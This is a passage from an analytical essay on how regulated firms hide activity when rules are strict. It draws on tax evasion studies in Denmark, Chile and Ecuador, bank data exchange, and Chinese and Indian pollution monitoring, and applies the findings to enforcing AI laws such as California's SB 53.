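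Firms can also hide in ways that can't be punished, such as not writing things down or fighting every case with good lawyers. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* found that deterring the punishable methods doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when several kinds of evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers pick the one that is hardest to find. A firm could similarly hide an AI system by running it in-house instead of selling it publicly.

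Better-hidden offenders may also do more harm. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In their model, higher fines lead the companies to spend more on secrecy, which makes detection less likely and can lead them to overcharge customers more. But this happens only where authorities also run a leniency programme, which reduces penalties for cartel members that confess.

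Sanchirico would rather make each dollar spent on hiding less effective. An offender who faces a $1 million fine will pay $100,000 to hide only if that cuts the chance of detection by at least ten percentage points. If investigators can hold the reduction to nine points, the offender won't pay. Courts already do something similar by making witnesses answer from memory without seeing the questions in advance, which makes rehearsing a false story less useful. Deals for informants and protection for whistleblowers make it harder for a group to keep a secret, because each member may gain by revealing it.

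More inspections don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose the regulator doubles its inspections, so that it finds 20 percent of firms that spend 1 on hiding and 6 percent of firms that spend 5. At the original penalty of 50, hiding now costs the firm 13 if it spends 1 and 10 if it spends 5. The firm therefore spends 5 and stays hidden, and its chance of detection falls from 10 percent to 6 despite the extra inspections.

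### An outside record or a lighter rule

The regulator would do better with information that the firm can't influence. Suppose a cloud provider has to tell the regulator which firms run certain kinds of system, and these records give a 20 percent chance of detection whatever the firm spends on hiding. At the original penalty of 50, hiding costs 2 + 1 + 10 = 13, or 12 if the firm realises its effort is wasted and stops spending on it. Being seen costs 11, so the firm declares in both cases. But if the records were only slightly less reliable, with a chance of detection below 18 percent, a firm that spends nothing on effort would go back to hiding.

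The government could instead cut the cost of being seen from 11 to 7 by shortening the approval process or dropping some requirements. Declaring would then cost less than hiding, which costs 8. The regulator would need no new source of information, but it would give up whatever protection those requirements provided.

That protection matters more for a second firm, whose system is worth only 9 but whose costs are the same. Being seen would cost it 11, so the strict rule would keep it from deploying if it couldn't hide. But hiding costs only 8, so it deploys out of sight and makes a profit of 1.

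| Policy | Firm whose system is worth 20 | Firm whose system is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule: being seen costs 11, penalty 50 | Hides; 10% chance of detection | Hides; 10% chance of detection |
| Penalty doubled to 100 | Hides; 3% chance of detection | Abandons the system |
| Outside record, penalty 50 | Declares | Abandons the system |
| Lighter rule: being seen costs 7, penalty 50 | Declares | Declares |

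Doubling the penalty stops the second firm from using its system, because the system is worth only 9 and even the cheapest way of hiding it now costs 10. But it also pushes the first firm's more valuable system further out of sight. The lighter rule brings both systems into view but leaves the less valuable one in use. That is good if the system is fairly safe, or if officials can fix its faults once they know about it, but bad if the strict rule was meant to stop systems like it.

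Suppose the two kinds of firm are equally common, their systems are equally dangerous, and both would operate openly under a loose rule. Under the original strict rule both hide, so the rule makes people worse off if hiding adds any harm at all. With the doubled penalty, half the firms give up and half hide, so the strict rule is better than the loose one if a hidden system is less than twice as harmful as a visible one. That condition may be hard to meet, since a hidden system with a 3 percent chance of detection will probably run for a long time. With the outside record, one kind of firm gives up and the other operates openly.

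Neither remedy deals well with reclassification. A firm that judges its own system exempt can keep selling openly, so it loses no business. If it pays its lawyers 1 and faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 20, reclassification costs an expected 3, less than the cost of being seen even under the lighter rule. The cloud provider's record would show that the system exists, but someone would still have to check whether the firm had read the rule correctly.

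### Penalties that courts hesitate to impose

A larger penalty can also make a conviction less likely, even if the firm does nothing more to hide. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) modelled courts that convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, a wrongful conviction does more damage, so judges and juries want stronger evidence and convict less often. Andreoni showed that maximum penalties for every offence could therefore encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

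Suppose the regulator finds 20 percent of hidden systems and the courts uphold half of the resulting cases, which gives the original 10 percent chance of a penalty. If the penalty doubles to 100 and the courts respond by upholding only a fifth of the cases, the chance of a penalty falls to 4 percent, and hiding costs 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, less than the original 8. In this model, a larger penalty can lead an honest firm to start hiding, which can't happen if only the firm's own effort changes. Doubling the penalty makes hiding cheaper whenever it more than halves the share of cases that succeed.

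It is uncertain how far this applies to AI rules, because SB 53 uses civil penalties, which generally require less proof than a criminal conviction, and Andreoni's result is theoretical. Officials might still hesitate to seek a fine that would bankrupt a company over a paperwork offence. Mungan (2018), in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, concluded that where offenders can avoid detection, the law should demand less proof than the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Courts that responded to large penalties as Andreoni expects would instead demand more proof.

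### Do firms behave like this?

Few firms probably write this calculation down, but many think about the evidence they leave behind. Sanchirico describes companies that pay staff or outside auditors to make sure employees delete old documents on schedule. The chip company Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day" and, at least once, served pizza, beer and champagne. Deleting old files is often legal and can be done for innocent reasons, so these examples show only that firms will spend money to control what an investigator might find.

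Companies can also misjudge whether hiding is worthwhile. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money, and paper piled up. The following year, after learning that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Enron, Andersen destroyed documents in bulk. A jury convicted it of obstruction in 2002, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. A firm that calculated well would have kept the shredding staff or stopped shredding when the inquiry began.

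Sanchirico argues that offenders who don't notice when their hiding becomes less effective probably won't notice a larger penalty either, so doubts about their rationality are no reason to prefer penalties to better evidence. Some managers may also dislike lying to officials. If a firm's directors would give up 4 to avoid lying, hiding costs them 12 in the original example, and they declare. In that case, the model overstates how many firms hide.

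Firms also have to guess their chance of being detected. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people respond to the probability of detection they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Authorities often don't publish the figure, and it varies with circumstances that outsiders can't see. A firm that puts its chance of detection at 20 percent thinks hiding costs 13 and declares. If it puts the chance at 4 percent, it thinks hiding costs 5. Tax offices have audited people for generations, but most AI regulators have barely begun work, so firms have little experience to go on. An outside record will therefore change behaviour only if firms know about it. Polinsky and Shavell add that if people take a year or more to notice better enforcement, a rise in detection from 10 to 15 percent may deter few of them in the meantime.

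The model's weakest assumption is probably that the firm acts as one person. Fines under AI laws fall mainly on companies, but a manager with different interests may decide whether to hide a system. For example, a product manager might lose a $300,000 bonus if an approval process delays a launch, and $1 million in future pay if the regulator discovers that she hid the system. At a 10 percent detection probability, hiding costs her $100,000 on average. Even with the outside record, it costs her only $200,000, so she hides the system although the company would do better to declare it.

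In theory the company can fix this itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm facing the right fine has good reason to monitor its employees and write contracts that discourage lawbreaking. But an employee can't pay more than she owns, and the threat of dismissal may not be enough, so they think personal criminal liability can sometimes be worthwhile. Employees' separate interests can also work against secrecy. Sanchirico describes a manager who tells her staff to shred their files but keeps a private set of her own, in case she later needs something to trade with prosecutors.

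## Detection probability: evidence from tax

If firms declare their AI systems because their managers dislike lying, they will hide fewer systems under a strict rule than a calculation of costs suggests. But if they declare because they expect officials to find out anyway, they could hide many systems when the rule is strict and checks are weak. Tax offices can help show which explanation is closer to the truth, because they deal with millions of people who must make declarations that cost them money, and can audit some of them at random.

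At first sight, the tax evidence suggests that people are honest even when they face little risk of punishment. When researchers studied Denmark in 2007, its tax office audited 4.2 percent of individual returns and rarely imposed fines, because officials find it hard to tell fraud from honest mistakes. Even if every audit had found all the missing income and the fine had equalled the unpaid tax, each krone of evaded tax would have cost the evader only about 0.08 kroner on average. Someone who cared only about money would then have evaded a lot, yet Danes evaded little. Many economists concluded from such figures that guilt, patriotism or social norms keep people honest.

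### Random audits in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) offered a different explanation in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, arguing that the audit rate is a poor guide to the detection probability. Danish employers, banks and pension funds send most of their figures to the tax office by the end of January. The office uses these third-party reports to fill in each person's return, which it sends out in mid-March, and people have until 1 May to change it. If a nurse deletes part of her salary, a computer will find the mismatch whether or not anyone audits her. If she leaves out cash from a weekend job, the office may have nothing to compare her return with.

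The researchers tested this with the Danish tax agency on a representative sample of about 42,800 people. The agency thoroughly audited the returns that half of them filed in 2007, without saying that the audits were part of a study. It did not audit the other half, even when their returns looked suspicious. The audits took up 21 percent of the agency's audit resources that year.

The auditors found that people had hidden about 1.8 percent of their net income. Third parties had reported 95 percent of all income, but the other 5 percent accounted for 87 percent of the detected evasion.

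| Type of income | Detected evasion, third-party-reported part | Detected evasion, self-reported part |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | 0.3% | 37% |
| Positive income only, before deductions and losses | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

People usually quote the 37 percent figure, but it probably overstates the contrast. Self-reported net income combines earnings with deductions and losses that nearly cancel them out, so any evasion is large relative to the small remainder. Kleven and colleagues point this out themselves, and the 15.8 percent figure avoids the problem. In the abstract of the published version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) gave no percentages and called the two rates "close to zero" and "substantial". All these figures leave out any evasion the auditors missed, most of which was probably in self-reported income.

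The self-employed are the best test of whether honesty explains the difference. They hid only 0.9 percent of the payments that their clients reported to the tax office, and they would have hidden more if they were less honest than employees. Nobody assigned third-party reporting to some kinds of income at random, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it is hard to think of another difference that would explain so large a gap.

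Women and church members evaded somewhat less than others, but traits such as sex, age, marriage, church membership and type of employer together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in whose returns the auditors corrected. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with the agency's computer warnings, explained about 17 percent. Kleven and colleagues also mention an earlier randomised experiment by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in which appeals to fairness and social norms had no effect on what people declared.

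Honesty may still play some part. As far as the Danish auditors could tell, people had declared most of the income that nobody else reported. American tax officials have assumed that their audits uncover less than a third of evasion. If the Danish audits were no better, people still declared roughly half of the income that nobody else reported, even though officials had little chance of finding the rest.

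In the second year, the agency tested how people respond when they expect closer checks. It told a random third of the employees by letter that it would certainly audit their next return, and told another third that it would audit half of their group. Among people who got no letter, 13.4 percent changed the return that the agency had filled in for them. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from people adding income or dropping deductions. The promise of a certain audit had about twice the effect of the 50 percent chance.

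The first year's audits also affected what people reported the following year. People who had been audited increased their reported net income by 2,554 kroner more than people who had not, or 45 percent of the amount the audits had uncovered. About nine-tenths of the increase was in self-reported income. The audits made no clear difference to income reported by third parties, presumably because people already expected the agency to check it.

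### Paper trails in Chile

Danish employers report wages because the law requires it. Value added tax (VAT) can also produce third-party reports, by giving firms a financial reason to record what their suppliers sold them. Chilean firms pay 19 percent VAT on the difference between their sales and the cost of their supplies. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for 1 million pesos, a receipt cuts the bakery's tax bill by 190,000 pesos and raises the mill's by the same amount. The mill would like to leave the sale out of its books, but the bakery wants it recorded. A person who buys a loaf gains nothing from a receipt, so no such record exists for the final sale.

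*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether the receipts that business buyers hold deter sellers from evading tax. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the Chilean tax office warned 102,031 randomly chosen firms that it was monitoring them and might audit them. The warning had much less effect on the sales firms reported to other businesses than on those they reported to the public, even within the same firm. An audit uncovers evasion more easily when the buyer holds a receipt, so if firms had been hiding equal shares of both kinds of sale, the warning should have had more effect on sales to businesses. Pomeranz concluded that firms had been hiding fewer of those sales before the warning.

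In a second experiment, the tax office picked firms it suspected of evasion and told a random half that an audit was coming. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, but their business customers did not. This fits the incentives, because a firm that expects an audit needs genuine receipts for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales.

Most of the firms kept handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit, so the records deterred evasion even though the tax office didn't routinely collect them. But the suspected firms and their suppliers had been evading tax despite the paper trail, and it took the threat of an audit to change that. An AI law could create a similar conflict of interest between buyer and seller, for example by making employers liable for a hiring tool's faults unless they keep proof that the seller registered it. That wouldn't help with systems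 that a company builds and uses itself, because there is no buyer to ask for the proof.

### Ecuador: more revenue, more costs

VAT records helped Ecuador's tax office much less when it used them to check company profits. The office could add up what a firm's customers claimed to have bought from it, and it also had data from card companies, customs and banks. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24 percent of company returns declared less revenue than these sources showed. In 2011 and 2012 the office emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms with such discrepancies to file corrected returns.

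Most firms ignored the request. Between 11 and 19 percent filed a new return, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived. The office could prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive to do for thousands of firms.

The firms that did respond admitted roughly what the office could already prove. When the notice gave the office's figure, firms that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the firms that filed a new return matched the figure exactly. Firms that knew only that a discrepancy existed raised their declared revenue by 36 cents per dollar.

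These firms also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every dollar of extra revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents for each dollar the office had found missing. If the responding firms had matched the office's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax, but the notices brought in about $2 million.

Some of the new costs may have been genuine. The tax office looked hardest at firms whose profits were low compared with their revenue, so a firm could attract less attention by leaving out revenue and real costs together, and 26 percent of all returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. But 28 percent of the firms that got a notice had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to do by mistake. The line firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could hardly check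 without a full audit. Carrillo and colleagues think at least some of the new costs were probably fake.

A tax on profit depends on revenue and costs, but the tax office had good outside data only on revenue. Firms that could no longer hide revenue could still invent costs. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar case from Philippine customs, where closer checks on one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

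AI rules also depend on several facts, such as whether a system exists, how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what people use it for. A cloud provider's records could establish the first two, but a company could still misdescribe the system's abilities and uses. Outside records may therefore lead firms to declare more systems without making the declarations accurate.

### Bank data across borders

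Until 2014, a tax office that wanted information about a foreign bank account generally had to ask for it case by case and explain why it suspected the owner. Governments then agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which they phased in from 2016. Under the standard, banks and other financial institutions identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and investment income every year to the local tax authority, which passes the data on to the customers' home countries. More than 100 countries began exchanging bank data in the second half of the 2010s, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026).

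Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that the new rules reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5 percent. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals* explains that they compared havens with other countries from 2014 to 2017 because the rules were not expected to reduce deposits elsewhere. Some of the effect may have come from the offshore disclosure programmes that many governments ran in those years. The United States, which has its own system and never joined the standard, became attractive to people who still wanted secrecy.

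The exchange probably did more to reveal money than to move it. In an earlier version of their paper, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) estimated that the exchange had closed about 70 percent of the gap between the tax Danes owed on offshore wealth and the tax they paid. The largest part of the response was people bringing money home. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, reviewed ten years of research and found that total offshore wealth had not fallen. The owners have largely left it where it was, but tax offices can now see much more of it. This is consistent with the 11.5 percent fall in deposits, since deposits are only one form of offshore wealth and that figure covers only the first few years.

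Denmark may be an unusually good case. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that countries with less capacity to process the reports may gain less. Enforcement by tax havens also matters. Parrinello describes research in which strict enforcement by a tax haven increased the return of money by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement produced no response.

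Some of the money went into assets that the standard didn't cover. About 9 percent of what left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into property in the United Kingdom, which banks don't report. Other people seem to have used a new citizenship to mislead their banks. Several countries sell citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and a customer who shows a bank the new passport may cause it to send its report to the wrong government. Haven deposits held from those countries rose by about 50 percent after they began selling citizenship.

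These escapes look like the cost-padding in Ecuador, but the outcome was better because the standard covered most of what people owned. Ecuadorian firms only had to enter higher costs on the same form, while investors who wanted to stay hidden had to sell shares and buy a house, or acquire a new nationality. Many investors evidently decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Do higher tax rates increase evasion?

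A higher tax rate makes it more expensive to declare the same income, much as a stricter AI rule makes it more expensive to declare the same system. Early studies of American audits produced conflicting results on how tax rates affect evasion. Using 1969 audits, Clotfelter found much more evasion at higher rates, but people with higher rates also had higher incomes, and the two effects were hard to separate. Feinstein combined audits from 1982 and 1985 to compare people with similar incomes but different rates, and found substantially less evasion at higher rates.

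Kleven and colleagues used a sharper test. In 2006, Denmark's tax rate on each extra krone rose from 49 to 62 percent once a person's taxable income passed 318,700 kroner. Almost five times as many self-employed people reported incomes right around that threshold as at nearby levels, so many of them were clearly adjusting their incomes to the tax. The audits could show whether they did this by hiding income. If a plumber had hidden income to stay below the threshold, the auditors would move him back above it, but if he had worked less or made a larger pension payment, the audit would leave his taxable income unchanged.

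Most of them stayed at the threshold after the audits. The researchers measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra krone. It was 0.14 before the audits and 0.09 after them, so evasion accounted for 0.05. At the threshold, the share that people keep falls by about a quarter, from 51 to 38 percent, so an elasticity of 0.05 means that evasion reduced reported income by less than 2 percent. For income from shares, where the tax rate jumped from 28 to 43 percent, the total response was far larger, but the part due to evasion was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Owners of small companies could choose how large a dividend to pay themselves. Any evasion that the auditors missed counts as legal avoidance in these figures, so the true share of evasion may be higher.

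Higher tax rates seem to increase evasion only a little, and much less than the absence of third-party reports does. People respond to higher rates mainly in legal ways. If AI firms behave similarly, a stricter rule would lead more of them to keep a training run just under the threshold or design a product to fit an exemption than to lie.

The Danish result may nevertheless understate how much strict AI rules encourage hiding, because of the way that tax penalties work. In the simplest version of the model in Kleven and colleagues, a taxpayer who cares only about expected income gains by hiding another krone as long as

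*p* × (1 + *θ*) × (1 + *ε*) < 1.

Here *p* is the detection probability, *θ* is the fine as a share of the unpaid tax, and *ε* measures how quickly the detection probability rises as the person hides more. The tax rate doesn't appear because when it goes up, the tax saved by evading rises in the same proportion as the back tax and the fine, so the two effects cancel out.

Unlike tax penalties, fines under AI laws don't grow with the burden a firm avoids. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, whether the firm avoided a week of paperwork or a year of delay. If a legislature makes such a rule more demanding, a firm saves more by hiding but faces the same penalty. To make the penalty rise too, as it does in tax law, the legislature would have to tie the fine to the burden the firm avoided.

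### When third-party reports work

Third-party reports are reliable only if the reporter gains nothing from a false one. A small firm can secretly agree with its workers to understate their wages, but in a large company too many people see the payroll to keep such an agreement secret. In the Danish audits, people who worked for firms with fewer than ten employees were more likely to have under-declared their income.

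Bank reporting has a similar weakness. Parrinello describes leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man that did not itself have to report 81 percent of the wealth that should have fallen under the standard. The rules let the bank pass the duty on to investment funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Some of these belonged to the clients whose money they held, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves. An AI developer that trained its models in its own data centres would be in the same position if the law relied on data-centre operators for reports.

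The regulator also has to match each report to the right person or firm. Tax authorities report that they could match between 82 and 96 percent of the foreign accounts that people held in their own names to a taxpayer. For accounts in the names of companies that only hold investments, Denmark and Great Britain could identify the true owners of only 60 percent. Across 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held 3 percent of the reported accounts but 48 percent of the money, so matching was worst where the sums were largest. A regulator could have the same trouble with a cloud provider's report if the customer were a subsidiary or a reseller, unless it required the same identifying number for the developer in every contract.

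Finally, the report has to concern something that both sides can count, such as a salary. An employer and a tax office may not agree on what kind of business a company is. The banking standard exempts "active" companies from naming their owners, and a company counts as active if less than half of its income and assets are passive, such as interest and rents. The customer chooses the label when opening the account, and a bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to question it. About half of the money held by entities was in companies labelled active. Many of these were surely real businesses, but the reports don't show how many were not.

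Computing power can be counted much as money can, and a data centre can record how many chips a customer used and for how long. But metering can't show whether a program that ranks job applicants performs only "a narrow procedural task". To find that out, a regulator has to examine the system or hear from someone who has seen it at work.

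## Hiding effort: evidence from environmental rules

For decades, environmental agencies have limited what plants may release from a chimney or drainpipe, and enforcing these limits depends on measuring what each plant emits. When a limit gets tighter, a plant's manager can reduce pollution or spend the money on making the figures look better. The second response is the hiding effort that Malik and Sanchirico described in theory.

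Outsiders used to have trouble telling which of these a manager had chosen, because the measurements came from the plant or from a monitor that ran on a publicly known schedule. Satellites now measure several pollutants, and researchers have used them to check the ground measurements.

### Chinese power plants after 2014

China gave its existing coal-fired power plants until 1 July 2014 to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide. The old limit was 400 milligrams per cubic metre of stack gas. The new limit was 200 for most plants and 50 for those in "key regions", mainly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Instruments in the stacks recorded sulphur dioxide levels every hour, and the plants uploaded the readings to a public website.

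Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected these readings for 256 plants in four provinces. A NASA satellite provided measurements for comparison, but it couldn't separate one plant's sulphur from its neighbour's. They therefore compared readings from only 35 plants, each of which made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

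| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −33% | −21% |
| Key regions | 50 | −51% | 0% |

(These are log points, which exaggerate large falls. The 51 percent is about 40 percent in ordinary terms.)

Plants under both new limits reported less pollution, with the larger drop under the severe limit, but the satellite detected a drop only where the limit was mild. The limits differed even more in practice than on paper, because plants in the other regions had averaged 170 milligrams before the deadline, already below their new limit, while plants in the key regions had averaged 89 and had to get down to 50.

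The result for the key regions is based on few plants, probably seven or eight judging by the number of monthly readings. A real fall of up to about 19 percent is within the margin of error. But the data do rule out a drop of about 33 percent, which the satellite should have detected if pollution had fallen in line with the plants' own readings, as it did elsewhere.

Karplus and colleagues looked for innocent explanations, such as other factories nearby polluting more and cancelling out the improvement. But those factories' monitors showed no increase, and the factories had no reason to lie because the new limit didn't apply to them. The plants may have shifted work to boilers that had no monitor, which would have made their readings accurate but misleading. The data also had suspicious gaps. In the key regions, plants sometimes stopped recording, for about 19 days on average, saying that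 their pollution controls weren't working properly, and reported much better compliance when the readings resumed.

Many plants evidently reported honestly, because about half of the hourly readings in the key regions exceeded the new limit after the deadline. Nearly half of the plants there still hadn't complied by June 2016. Smaller and older plants had the most trouble, since they often needed new equipment. Their managers had an incentive to falsify data, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Karplus and colleagues recommend stronger penalties for false data, and suggest that plants could have more time to meet tough standards.

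Over a longer period, China's air did get cleaner. According to *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter of Anthropogenic Sulfur*, another satellite study, by the mid-2010s controls had eliminated about 80 percent of the sulphur dioxide that Chinese coal would otherwise have released. This figure covers the whole country and many policies, so it doesn't show that the 2014 limits worked in the key regions, but it does show that strict limits and false readings can coexist with large real cuts in emissions.

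Satellite and ground figures can differ without fraud. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* found that reported emissions at several European power plants fell more steeply between 2005 and 2015 than satellite readings did. A satellite passes over at a fixed time of day and picks up other sources of sulphur, which could account for some of the difference. The Chinese comparison is more convincing because the gap appeared only where the limit was toughest.

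### Illegal dumping of used oil

Firms can also respond to a strict rule by moving the activity out of sight. If the legal ways to get rid of used engine oil become expensive, a garage can pour it down a drain at night. Sigman (1998), in *Midnight Dumping*, studied how often people reported such dumping to the US government's emergency notification system. Dumping increased when legal disposal or reuse cost more, including where states restricted legal disposal, and decreased when the threat of enforcement was greater.

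These figures count only the dumping that someone noticed and reported. Residents of states that worry enough about used oil to restrict its disposal might also look for dumping more carefully, which would make the restrictions seem to cause more dumping than they did. Even so, this is close to a direct test of whether people hide more when acting openly becomes more burdensome, and it shows that they do.

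The hidden activity here is more harmful than the visible one, which matters a great deal. An essay published by the Hoover Institution argues that illegal disposal can damage the environment much more severely than legal disposal, and raises the possibility that American hazardous-waste rules are counterproductive as a result. Settling the question requires knowing how many firms produced less waste for each one that dumped it illegally.

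Fullerton and Kinnaman (1995), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, showed that if the government can't tax dumping directly, it should tax products when people buy them and return money when people dispose of them legally, rather than charge for proper disposal. If a litre of oil carries a $2 deposit, a garage that pours it down the drain loses $2, whether or not anyone catches the garage.

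An AI regulator could similarly put a levy on rented computing power and refund it to firms that registered what they used it for. A firm that hid its use would then lose the refund even if it had no chance of being caught. However, a firm could still collect the refund by registering a false description.

### Tests on known dates

A polluter that knows when measurements will take place can hide its pollution without falsifying anything. The American Clean Air Act limits fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions on industry and can lose federal money for roads. About 600 monitoring sites sampled the air only every sixth day, because that cost about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the sampling dates in advance.

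Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around monitoring sites that sample every sixth day on sampling days and other days. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference must come from the sampling schedule. The air contained 1.6 percent fewer particles on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county had recently had clean air. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day monitor closed.

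Local governments may have helped arrange this. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to cut back on polluting activities, on days when the monitors were sampling. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood product makers, which often run below full capacity and can easily postpone work.

Most of the gap came from people polluting less on sampling days, and Zou found little sign that they made up for it on other days. Residents therefore got slightly cleaner air one day in six because of the timetable. But the timetable also meant that a county could appear to meet the limit when its average air did not, and so avoid the measures that would have cleaned the air every day. Sampling daily at all 600 sites would have cost about $12 million more a year.

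Other monitors missed the most polluted days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that coincided with expected bad air. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

Volkswagen's fraud, which became public in 2015, was much more deliberate. The company sold diesel cars that passed strict American emissions tests but polluted far above the limit on the road, so for years regulators could learn almost nothing from the test results about the cars in daily use. An AI law that requires tests only before release has a similar weakness, because the developer knows when the test takes place and can change the system afterwards.

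### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that produce a lot of pollution must send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. On paper the system is tough, since an auditor can lose its licence for a false report and a factory can lose its electricity for polluting too much. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories paid an average of about 24,000 for their audits, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

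For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

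The researchers also sent engineers to factories that had kept the old arrangement. According to the auditors, 7 percent of those factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported 73 percent of factories as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading looks more believable than a very low one. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

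Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old arrangement falsely showed that a factory complied. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the central fund paid them, so the difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the experiment.

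The factories responded by polluting less, although neither the limits nor the penalties had changed. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. At factories whose waste water gets no further treatment, a drop of that size in one common measure of water pollution would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

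Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings under the limit barely rose. This is probably because honest reports were likely to lead to a serious penalty only for factories far over the limit. When an inspector found a factory slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10 percent of the time. At more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time.

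The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. The new arrangement didn't increase participation, and in each of the two years about three in ten factories sent in no audit.

China's central government had similar trouble with its cities, whose leaders' careers depended partly on clean air. It first tried to take people out of the measurement by installing automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings for coarse particles just before and after each city switched over. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher, though the air itself wouldn't have changed overnight. According to the American Economic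 Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the study covered 123 cities. Readings rose in more than 70 percent of them, and in 33 the rise was too large to be chance. People in these cities also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably led many to go without protection.

Some officials then tampered with the automatic monitors by spraying water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the monitors to six private firms that it chose and paid, much as in the Gujarat experiment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities got round this by giving those firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Only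 cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion did this.

After such a contract, the monitors showed cleaner air but satellites didn't. Officials also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's gains.

Companies that test AI models for safety could face the same temptation. Paying them from a central fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer could still offer a lenient tester consulting work or early access to its next model. A regulator could ban such side deals, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that China didn't do so because the firms might then have refused to bid. The number of organisations able to test a frontier model is also small, so a ban could carry the same risk.

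### Fines and honest reports

American research on water pollution is more favourable to strict enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills measured their own discharges and reported them monthly. One additional fine for excessive discharges reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because the fine showed that the regulator was willing to punish. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine.

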